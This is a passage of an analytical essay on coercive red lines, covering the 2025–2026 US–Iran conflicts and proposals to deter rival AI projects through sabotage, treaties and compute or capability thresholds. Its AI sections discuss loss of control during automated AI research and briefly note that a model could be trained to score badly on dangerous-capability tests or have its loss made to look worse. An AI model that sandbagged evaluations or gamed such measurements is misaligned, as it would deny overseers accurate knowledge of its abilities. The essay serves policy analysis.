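If the line was the killing of protesters, Iran had clearly crossed it, and the attack was late enforcement. But the attack came seven weeks after the worst massacres, and American demands in between had been about other things. If the line was a nuclear weapon, the IAEA had found no evidence that Iran was building one. Trump said in his State of the Union address that month that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme, though he had described it as obliterated. If the line was enrichment itself, Iran had shut inspectors out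 and so could not prove that it had stopped. If the line was the ten-day deadline, Iran had not yet missed it.

On the day of the attack, Trump said he wanted the government to fall, and he also cited Iran's missiles, its support for Hezbollah and Hamas, and the seizure of American hostages in 1979. A government can't avoid punishment by changing its conduct if the punisher wants to remove it. By the definition in the opening section, the attack is easier to classify as force without a clear crossing of a red line than as enforcement, though the killing of the protesters complicates this.

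The June 2025 war can more plausibly be called late enforcement, because its main targets were the uranium plants that Israel had been threatening to attack for twenty years.

### Ultimatums in wartime

Iran fired missiles at Israel within about two and a half hours and later attacked American bases and the Gulf states. It also stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States then shifted its demands to reopening the strait and set a series of deadlines. The table draws on ABC News' *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (2026) and WGAU's *Trump frequently announces he's halting strikes in Iran. But they keep happening* (2026).

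| Date in 2026 | Threat or deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Destroy Iran's power plants unless the strait opens | Trump postponed the strikes twice, until 6 April |
| 7 April | "A whole civilization will die tonight" | Two-week ceasefire, less than two hours before the deadline |
| 21 April | Ceasefire due to expire | Trump extended it indefinitely; American strikes on Iranian tankers on 8 May |
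| 17 May | "Nothing left" of Iran unless it moved fast | Trump called off a major attack the next day; American strikes resumed by 27 May |
| 11 June | Hit Iran "VERY HARD TONIGHT" | Called off within hours; memorandum signed on 17 June |
| 1 August | Massive strike on Iran's energy industry | Called off for new talks |

ABC News counted seven such reversals by early August and concluded that the method had not worked. That conclusion is slightly harsh, since the threats of 7 April and 11 June each came just before an agreement. But Iran kept the strait closed after the April ceasefire, and the June agreement lasted less than three weeks.

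Most of the attacks the United States carried out during these months were smaller than the ones it had announced. An Iranian officer who studied the pattern could conclude that the United States was unlikely to carry out in full a threat to destroy the whole electricity system, but might launch a smaller strike at any time. The threats were so extreme that carrying them out would have hurt the United States too, by raising oil prices further and exposing it to accusations of war crimes. Trump had the reputation for being occasionally unreasonable that Schelling recommended, but he used it so often that Iran had many chances to see what usually followed his threats.

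The memorandum of 17 June called for a permanent end to the fighting and for reopening the strait, and gave the two sides 60 days to settle the future of Iran's nuclear programme. The United States lifted the naval blockade of Iran that it had begun in April. After Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait, Trump ordered new strikes on 7 July, and the United States reimposed the blockade a week later. In *Trump's Iran Deal Has Collapsed, Leaving the U.S. With Few Good Options*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the historian Max Boot argued that Trump had no military way to change the regime and faced the same dilemmas as at the start.

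On 3 August Trump said he had scrapped "the biggest attack since World War II" at the request of Gulf leaders, and that new talks were Iran's "last chance" (AP, *President Trump warns Iran of ‘last chance’ to sign a deal*, 2026). The 60 days ran out in mid-August without a settlement (Stephen N R, *Trump’s 60-day Iran deadline expires. The war goes on*). Ravid reported that by 25 August Rubio was telling allies the United States was moving from strikes to sanctions (*Rubio tells allies U.S. shifting from strikes to sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

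### Why the second war cost so much more

The US Defense Department estimated in November 2026 that the war had cost it $48.3 billion in military spending alone. The closure of the strait caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record and raised prices for fuel, fertiliser and food around the world. Thousands of people have died. On the first day, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, where Iranian media reported 180 killed. AP noted in August that the United States was running low on munitions. In November the Republicans lost control of Congress. *Trump says no Iran deal* (Croucher, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying that "the reason we lost is the war".

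The United States lost very little in the June 2025 war, and that success probably made another attack look low-risk. But the risk depends on what the attacker is trying to do. In 2025 Iran's rulers could expect to survive if they kept their response small, and they gave warning before firing at an American base. In 2026 the first strikes killed the supreme leader, and Trump called on Iranians to overthrow the rest of the government. Iran then had much less reason to hold back its most damaging options, including disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Hezbollah, which had stayed out in 2025, began firing rockets at Israel on 2 March.

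Suppose, again with invented numbers, that closing the strait would do the United States 100 units of harm. If there is a 5% chance that Iran's leaders would close it in response to a limited raid, that adds 5 units to the expected harm from striking. If there is an 80% chance that they would close it when fighting for their lives, that adds 80. A planner who took the 2025 figure as a general measure of Iranian weakness would underestimate the expected harm from the second war by 75 units. Perry's warning about North Korea rested on the same distinction, because he most feared what its rulers would do once they saw their regime falling.

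### Uranium and inspectors in December 2026

After nine months of war, the United States still had not obtained the uranium. Inspectors had no access to the sites bombed in 2025, and in the previous quarter they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran's stated reasons for denying access were security and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme. A government whose plants have been bombed has reason to worry about who will read a list of what survived, but the security argument is also partly an excuse, since Iran gains from secrecy.

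On 10 November Rubio told reporters that sanctions and the blockade were working so well that Trump did not need major combat (Lewis and Pamuk (2026), *Rubio says no need for major combat operations against Iran*). He privately told allied ministers that this was a third option besides returning to war and signing a bad deal, and that it had no end date. Ravid (2026), in *Trump swung between war and diplomacy — then chose a third way*, adds that the policy directly conflicted with an order from Iran's new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, to end the state of "no war, no deal". Iran's Revolutionary Guards might take that order as permission for larger attacks.

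Qatar proposed a two-day exchange in which the United States would lift the blockade and release some Iranian money, Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites, and the strait would reopen on the second day. Trump wrote on 12 November, "We don't need a deal with Iran." Ten days later he was threatening new strikes in 2027 if talks failed (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail*). On 4 December, *Trump Declares He's Done Chasing a Deal With Iran* (Charles, 2026) reported that Trump had stopped pursuing an agreement but would keep the blockade.

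The United States began in 2025 by demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium. It may have achieved that for now, because most of Iran's centrifuges are broken. It also wanted to be sure that Iran could not make a bomb, but it knows less about that now than it did in May 2025.

### What Iran expected

The New York Times reported in June 2025, citing officials close to Iran's leaders, that the leaders had been preparing for an Israeli attack in case the talks failed, but did not expect one before the next round, due on 15 June. They dismissed reports of an imminent attack as propaganda meant to extract concessions, and several commanders were sleeping at home when Israel killed them.

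This partly supports the claim that earlier inaction misled Iran. Israel had threatened an attack since before 2010 and let many dates pass without attacking. But in June the Iranians mostly misjudged the timing, and for more recent reasons. Trump had publicly restrained Israel for weeks, and a meeting was scheduled.

Past inaction was also poor evidence about 2025. Suppose an Iranian analyst thought it equally likely that Israel was always bluffing and that Israel would strike as soon as Hezbollah could no longer punish it. Israel would hold back under either theory while Hezbollah was strong, so fifteen quiet years couldn't show which was right. The theories differ only about what Israel would do after Hezbollah was weakened in the autumn of 2024. If the second implies a 50% chance of an attack within a year, the analyst should put the overall chance at 25%, up from close to zero. Iran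 would have done better to judge the threat by Israel's power and interests at the time, as Press's theory recommends, than by the record of missed deadlines.

Iran was more alert in February 2026 than it had been in June 2025. Khamenei had reportedly moved to a bunker in January. Between 15 and 20 February Iran exported oil at three times its normal rate and ran down its storage, which looks like preparation for an interruption. It fired its first missiles within hours of being attacked, whereas in June 2025 its first large salvo had taken most of a day. Yet Khamenei and other senior officials were meeting at his residential compound on the morning of 28 February. They seem to have expected a war, but not that day, and the next round of talks was again only days away.

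Both attacks showed that a threat can be carried out even when a rival doubts it. They didn't make later American threats work well, though Iran could no longer think that Trump never followed through. The attacks had weakened the assurance that Iran could avoid being attacked by complying. Iran was negotiating both times it was attacked, and the second attack came before the deadline had passed.

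Suppose that giving up its uranium would do Iran 15 units of harm and an attack would do 50, and that Iran expects a 60% chance of attack if it refuses. Refusing then carries an expected harm of 30, so Iran should give up the uranium if doing so would make it safe. But if it expects a 35% chance of attack even after giving up the uranium, doing so reduces the expected harm from an attack by only 12.5, which is less than the 15 units of harm from giving it up, so Iran should keep it. Iran's negotiators behaved as though they were worried about being attacked even after giving way. Ravid reported that Qatar's prime minister wanted China and European countries as guarantors because Iran suspected that Trump would sign an agreement and resume the war a few months later.

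### Bombing and the wish for a bomb

An attack can reduce a country's ability to build a bomb while giving it a stronger reason to want one. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein secretly began a much larger programme, which inspectors uncovered only after he lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iran now has a similar motive, since it was bombed twice without having built a weapon, while Trump has held summits with nuclear-armed North Korea. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons and apparently never ordered a bomb, is also dead.

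There is still no public evidence that Iran has decided to build a nuclear weapon. Its peace proposal in April 2026 included a commitment not to seek nuclear weapons, though the head of its atomic energy organisation said that same week that any attempt to limit its enrichment would fail. Trying to build one would also be a serious risk while Iran is under blockade, its airspace is open to attack and foreign intelligence services are inside its government. Israel would probably detect the attempt, judging by how many of Iran's commanders and scientists it had found in their homes.

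Supporters of the strikes can fairly say that in May 2025 Iran was a few days from having enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb, and that it is probably further away now. That depends on what happened to the 440.9 kilograms of uranium. If it lies crushed under the rubble, the attacks set Iran back years. But if a tenth of it was moved to a workshop with a few hundred centrifuges, Iran could be only weeks from having enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb.

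## Proposals to threaten rival AI projects, 2025 to 2026

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project before it could succeed. They expected the prospect of sabotage to discourage anyone from starting one, and called the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Three months after American bombers attacked Fordow, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compared the plan with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

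The idea of bombing data centres dates back to at least 2023, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

### Why a state might attack someone else's AI

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would most likely reach it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if all that labour made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

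A small lead could then become a large one. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, puts China about six months behind the United States. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The leader might use that advantage to build weapons that could find nuclear submarines or stop incoming missiles, leaving its rivals unable to deter it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such weapons. The paper adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

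The other fear is that the leader loses control of its system, which would endanger every country. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the likely result of a recursion run at full speed. A rival government therefore has a reason to interfere whether it expects the leader to keep control of the system or lose it.

### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions against an AI project:

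| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing the model, secretly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

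According to these proposals, states will probably not need missiles to threaten a rival AI project, because they could sabotage its training runs instead. The results of training a large model are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck.

States would attack a rival's AI project if it was "destabilizing", meaning a bid for dominance over other states. The clearest example is a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI with little human involvement. States would leave alone data centres that only run consumer services. To keep small attacks from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain the ladder of escalating attacks to each other, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections. They also want states not to bury data centres out of reach. An underground site could take three to five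 times as long to build, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

They think much of this arrangement already exists, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and damage.

### Where the line would be

Wildeford and Delaney object that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so a state could approach superintelligence in small steps (salami tactics). A company whose AI systems do 80% of its research in the spring and 85% in the autumn hasn't visibly crossed a red line. Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be in the early stages of speeding up its own development, because so much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

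David Abecassis describes another difficulty in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. A model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, so a developer can approach the red line without aiming for it. Engineers can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training. A state that waits for fully automated research before reacting would be acting at the last possible moment.

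Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing its successors is a definite activity, and that most projections allow months or years between the start of that activity and superintelligence. They also say deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify a vague line through talks or a first, limited act of sabotage.

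The power grid is a weak comparison for automated AI research. A national blackout is sudden and obvious, and a rival gains little by causing one in peacetime. Automating AI research is gradual and profitable, so companies have a reason to keep testing a vague limit on it.

### Seeing a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies would watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and leaves much less to photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost far less than its American competitors. Intelligence agencies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, and a target may not believe that a spy who copies its research is only checking for danger. (Hendrycks edits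 AI Frontiers, so he published this criticism of his own proposal.)

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or that it might miss a real bid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real bid in a given year is 5%, that spies would detect 90% of real bids, and that they would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of alarms would then be correct.

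Inspections would help, but Abecassis considers the reasoning circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have these problems. They argue that frightened governments with poor information might attack each other anyway, and that under MAIM they would at least have an escalation ladder, talks and a reason to open their data centres. That is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger. But it doesn't make the alarms more accurate, and a government that has promised to act on them is under more pressure to do so.

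### Would an attack stop the project?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop a rival's AI project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a copy saved before the damage. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild data centres or spread its training over many sites.

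Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a government threatened with sabotage may as well continue its project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as by having it sabotaged.

The opening section's rule, G > p × C, shows how much this matters. If a project would be worth 100 to a government if it succeeded and would cost 10 to attempt, G is 90. If sabotage only destroys the project, C is the 100 the government hoped for, and it will try unless it thinks sabotage is at least 90% likely to succeed. If rivals would also do 90 of harm to its power plants or other assets, C is 190 and a 47% chance is enough to deter it. But such attacks are much closer to ordinary war, which is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would need dangerous escalation to work.

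In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and may choose safer methods if rivals single out the riskiest ones. If it hardens its project and refuses all talks, its rivals learn what it intends. They also doubt that a government would go ahead regardless of the consequences.

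This claim is more modest than the original proposal's, in which states had to assume that rivals would disable their projects before completion. A delay could still be very valuable if governments used it to negotiate. But a delay of a few months justifies much less risk than stopping the project would, so the argument supports covert sabotage better than it supports missile strikes.

The victim of an attack might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which could deter China from attempting one. They add that training an AI model is a normal activity today, while bombing a data centre is not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change, arguing that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

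In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. He treats the steps as largely independent, though he also says that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response. He adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so the United States might wrongly think China was bluffing.

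### A line written into a treaty

Abecassis wanted to move the line back to things that outsiders can count, such as chip factories and large clusters of chips. He and his colleagues at the institute then wrote a draft treaty on that principle. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes:

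| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Owning more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in monitored facilities |

The limits are strict enough that the treaty would have banned the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, because the computing needed for a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After two years without that ban, a training run just under the limit could achieve what had previously taken nine times as much computing.

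The treaty sets out several steps before force. A government that suspects a violation asks for an explanation, and the accused must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, can order an inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The article on those actions cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and states that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against the development of superintelligence. States outside the treaty would face limits on chip exports and then sanctions before anyone disrupted their projects.

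Under MAIM, each state judges for itself when a rival has gone too far. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give states an agreed numerical threshold and inspectors to consult first, which should reduce false alarms. But an inspection would need the council's consensus, so China or the United States could apparently block an inspection of itself, much as Russia used its veto to shield Syria. The treaty partly allows for this by letting both countries run their own verification with access to all its data. Scher and colleagues also concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. If the two countries fell out, they would therefore go back to threatening each other, though with better information than they would start with under MAIM.

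Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty and propose building up to it in stages.

### What AI researchers thought

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split over whether red lines were a good way to deal with it. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments", so a researcher could support one without supporting air strikes.

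Even supporters saw problems. A precise threshold, such as a test score, can stop matching the danger it is supposed to mark, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One company researcher called checking compliance "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. A former company researcher compared a red line to a supervisor who is as stupid as possible but also the most trustworthy.

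Almost all of them favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. But of the 20 who clearly said what they expected companies to do with models capable of AI research, half expected them to keep the models in-house and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models in-house, foreign governments will find it hard to monitor the systems that they most want to watch.

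The sample was small and not random. The interviewers invited 182 people, and 10 of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view, and some participants may have changed their minds since 2025.

### Official threats, and the data centres hit in the Iran war

No government appears to have publicly threatened force to stop another country's AI development. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, there were no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping it. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that the American government was determined to win the AI race, while China did not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. China's position may partly explain the absence of threats, since a government that isn't racing may not see what it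 stands to lose. Secret sabotage is harder to rule out, because its victims might not recognise it or might keep quiet.

Some red lines for AI come with no threat of enforcement. For example, a consensus statement that scientists issued in Beijing says no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, but it specifies no punishment for violations.

Iran attacked data centres in 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. In March its drones hit Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). In July the Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (TechSpot, 2026).

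*Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), by Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, described these attacks as retaliation for the American and Israeli attacks. Iran was already at war and hit the property of an American company within its reach, as it had hit American bases. It was not trying to stop anyone from developing AI, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether a government at peace would bomb a rival's AI project.

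The strikes in the Gulf do show how badly drones and missiles can damage data centres. In September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates, and its Bahrain operation was effectively offline. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the long outage was testing the region's multibillion-dollar ambitions. But Amazon has data centres in many other countries and had committed $220 billion to new infrastructure in 2026 alone. The customers who lost their data for good had kept it in one place, so an AI developer with copies of its model elsewhere would still have the model if a strike destroyed its chips.

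## What the past cases imply for a threat to strike an AI project

Suppose a government announces that it will bomb the data centres of any foreign AI project that passes a stated threshold. It could set the threshold at an amount of training computation, at the share of AI research that AI does, or at a dangerous ability that a model shows in a test. By the standards in the opening section, the line should be precise, cover every route to the danger, forbid something outsiders can check, and stand out from the points on either side of it. None of the three thresholds does well on all four:

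| Threshold | Precise? | Complete? | Verifiable? | Conspicuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in training | Yes, once everyone agrees what counts | No, it misses strong models | Only with the developer's records | Slightly, as a round number |
| AI leads half of a developer's AI research | No | Partly, since it measures work and not results | Barely, even for invited experts | No |
| A model passes a test of a dangerous ability | The score is, the ability isn't | No, it covers only what the test covers | Only by someone who can run the model | Only if the developer publishes the result |

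### A line at training compute

Most of the Claude models that the American company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. The company's chief science officer disclosed this in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A government whose red line was 10^26 operations would have had no declared reason to object to any of those models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the figures bad news for treaties based on counting computation, though a reader pointed out in reply that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26.

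Outsiders had also been wrong about whether these models had crossed the line. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said people generally overestimated the computation behind Claude, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Developers usually keep these figures secret from competitors. A spy agency that relied on the public estimates could have reported crossings that never happened. A government that has promised to bomb may start a war on such false evidence, whereas a regulator making the same mistake would send an unnecessary letter.

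The government could lower the line. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators use 10^25 FLOPs, although it expects this to catch more of its own models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, complained that this is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models and would burden small developers with the cost of complying with safety rules (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). A threat of air strikes at 10^25 would cover many projects that no government would go to war over, so few of their owners would believe it.

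Any fixed limit on computation also goes out of date. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft treaty, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in just over two years. The government would have to keep lowering its line, and each change would give the rival reason to question whether it had been serious about the previous one.

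It is hard to measure what the training achieved. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, proposed that developers hold to common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that this ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of abilities and o3 scored 149 (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*).

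凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reported that Kaplan also thought a developer could make its model's loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Pachocki had voluntary limits in mind, but a developer that expected to be bombed would have a much stronger reason to cheat.

### A line at AI's share of the research

The share of AI research done by AI comes closer to measuring what governments fear, a project that speeds itself up. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this share as one of three things developers should report. Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and about 26% in August.

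*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic got the August figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, grouped them, and had Claude investigate how much of each task AI did. A separate Claude model then graded the results on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, led 26% of it, and did none of it with full autonomy. If a government forbade AI from doing "most" AI research, the same company could therefore be far over the limit or well under it, depending on which level of involvement the government counted.

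In November, OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), but it measured other things, including how many lines of code its staff changed and experiments they ran. A threat aimed at both companies would need a common measure, which they don't yet have.

The share is also only a proxy for speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent months inside Anthropic trying to estimate how much AI was accelerating its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in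 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, and Anthropic may have had the same jump a year later.

This disagreement would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to bomb. The pace of AI development may keep rising if AI is speeding it up, but it may settle at the new level if Anthropic has only adopted a better training method.

METR probably had better access to Anthropic than any foreign spy agency could count on, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". In August, Anthropic had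 said that it did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed of its research (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). Judging whether a company had crossed its own line thus took months of access and a close reading of two documents. For other developers, outsiders depend on what CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information".

### A line at a tested ability

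A government could instead forbid models with a specific, alarming capability, such as running a whole AI research project unaided or breaking into a power grid. This red line comes closest to the harm itself. It resembles a red line at a nuclear test, but a violation would be harder to detect because a developer can test a model in private, while a nuclear test sends out seismic waves that other countries can measure.

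By the time outsiders hear of a dangerous ability, the developer may have had it for months. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model did much better than the best one on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Twelve of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for companies to keep research-capable models to themselves.

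Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale for AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does. A rise from 80% to 85% on a test might be trivial, or it might separate a model that needs help from one that doesn't. A rival could always say that its model was slightly below the line, and a developer under threat could train its model to do badly on the test or never run the test at all.

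Of the three, compute is still the best basis for a threat, because inspectors could at least count it. But the line would have to be much lower than 10^26, and the government would need a way to exempt harmless projects.

### Six months and four years

The governments in the earlier cases took years to use force, when they used it at all:

| Crossing | First attack that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
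| Sarin attack on Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | American missiles, 7 April 2017 | 3 years 7 months |
| Iran's first uranium enriched to 60%, April 2021 | Israeli air attack, 13 June 2025 | 4 years 2 months |
| North Korea's first nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | None by December 2026 | More than 20 years |

If a government took as long to act against an AI project as Israel did over Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, the project would no longer resemble the one it had warned about. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. If it keeps rising by about 4 percentage points a month, it will reach half in February 2027 and 90% by the end of that year. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve common when a new method spreads, it passed half in October 2026. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by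 mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

Even a much quicker government would have to draw its line early. Suppose its spies need three months to notice a crossing, its analysts need two more to agree on it, and its diplomats need three for a demand and a deadline. In those eight months, the share of research that AI leads rises by about 33 points. To stop a project before that share reaches half, the government has to set its line at about 17%. A project at 17% does nobody much harm, and a leader who asks then whether the situation is serious may answer "Perhaps not," as Clinton did over North Korea in 1994.

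The table does not show how fast a government can act. The US missile strike on Syria in April 2017 was a response to a new sarin attack three days earlier, and was not planned as punishment for Ghouta. Neither Israel nor the United States had declared 60% enrichment a red line when Iran began it. The long delays happened because leaders didn't want to strike or were waiting for a strike to become safer. They might strike sooner if an AI project frightened them enough.

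The 26% share also doesn't measure how close anyone is to superintelligence. Claude did that work under human supervision, and Claude models did the grading. The share started near zero, where fast growth is easy, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

Israel gained by waiting, because Hezbollah and Iran's air defences both grew weaker while the enrichment plants stayed where they were. A state that waits for an easier chance to strike an AI project may lose by waiting, since better AI could help the rival defend its networks and find the attacker's weaknesses. Barak had a similar fear about Fordow, that Israel would soon be unable to attack at all.

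### Where the comparison weakens

The United States and China can answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which Syria and Iran could not. North Korea after 2006 is the nearest precedent, and nobody has struck it. For this reason alone, a threat to bomb an American or Chinese data centre is much harder to believe than any threat in the earlier sections.

The argument for believing a threat to strike an AI project is that more is at stake than in a case like Syria, where Assad's sarin did not endanger American cities. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that if states think advanced AI will let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to fight a preventive war, especially if the owner can't credibly promise not to use it that way. A state that expected to lose its independence would attack because waiting looked worse, even if it had no reputation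 to protect, and its rival could see that.

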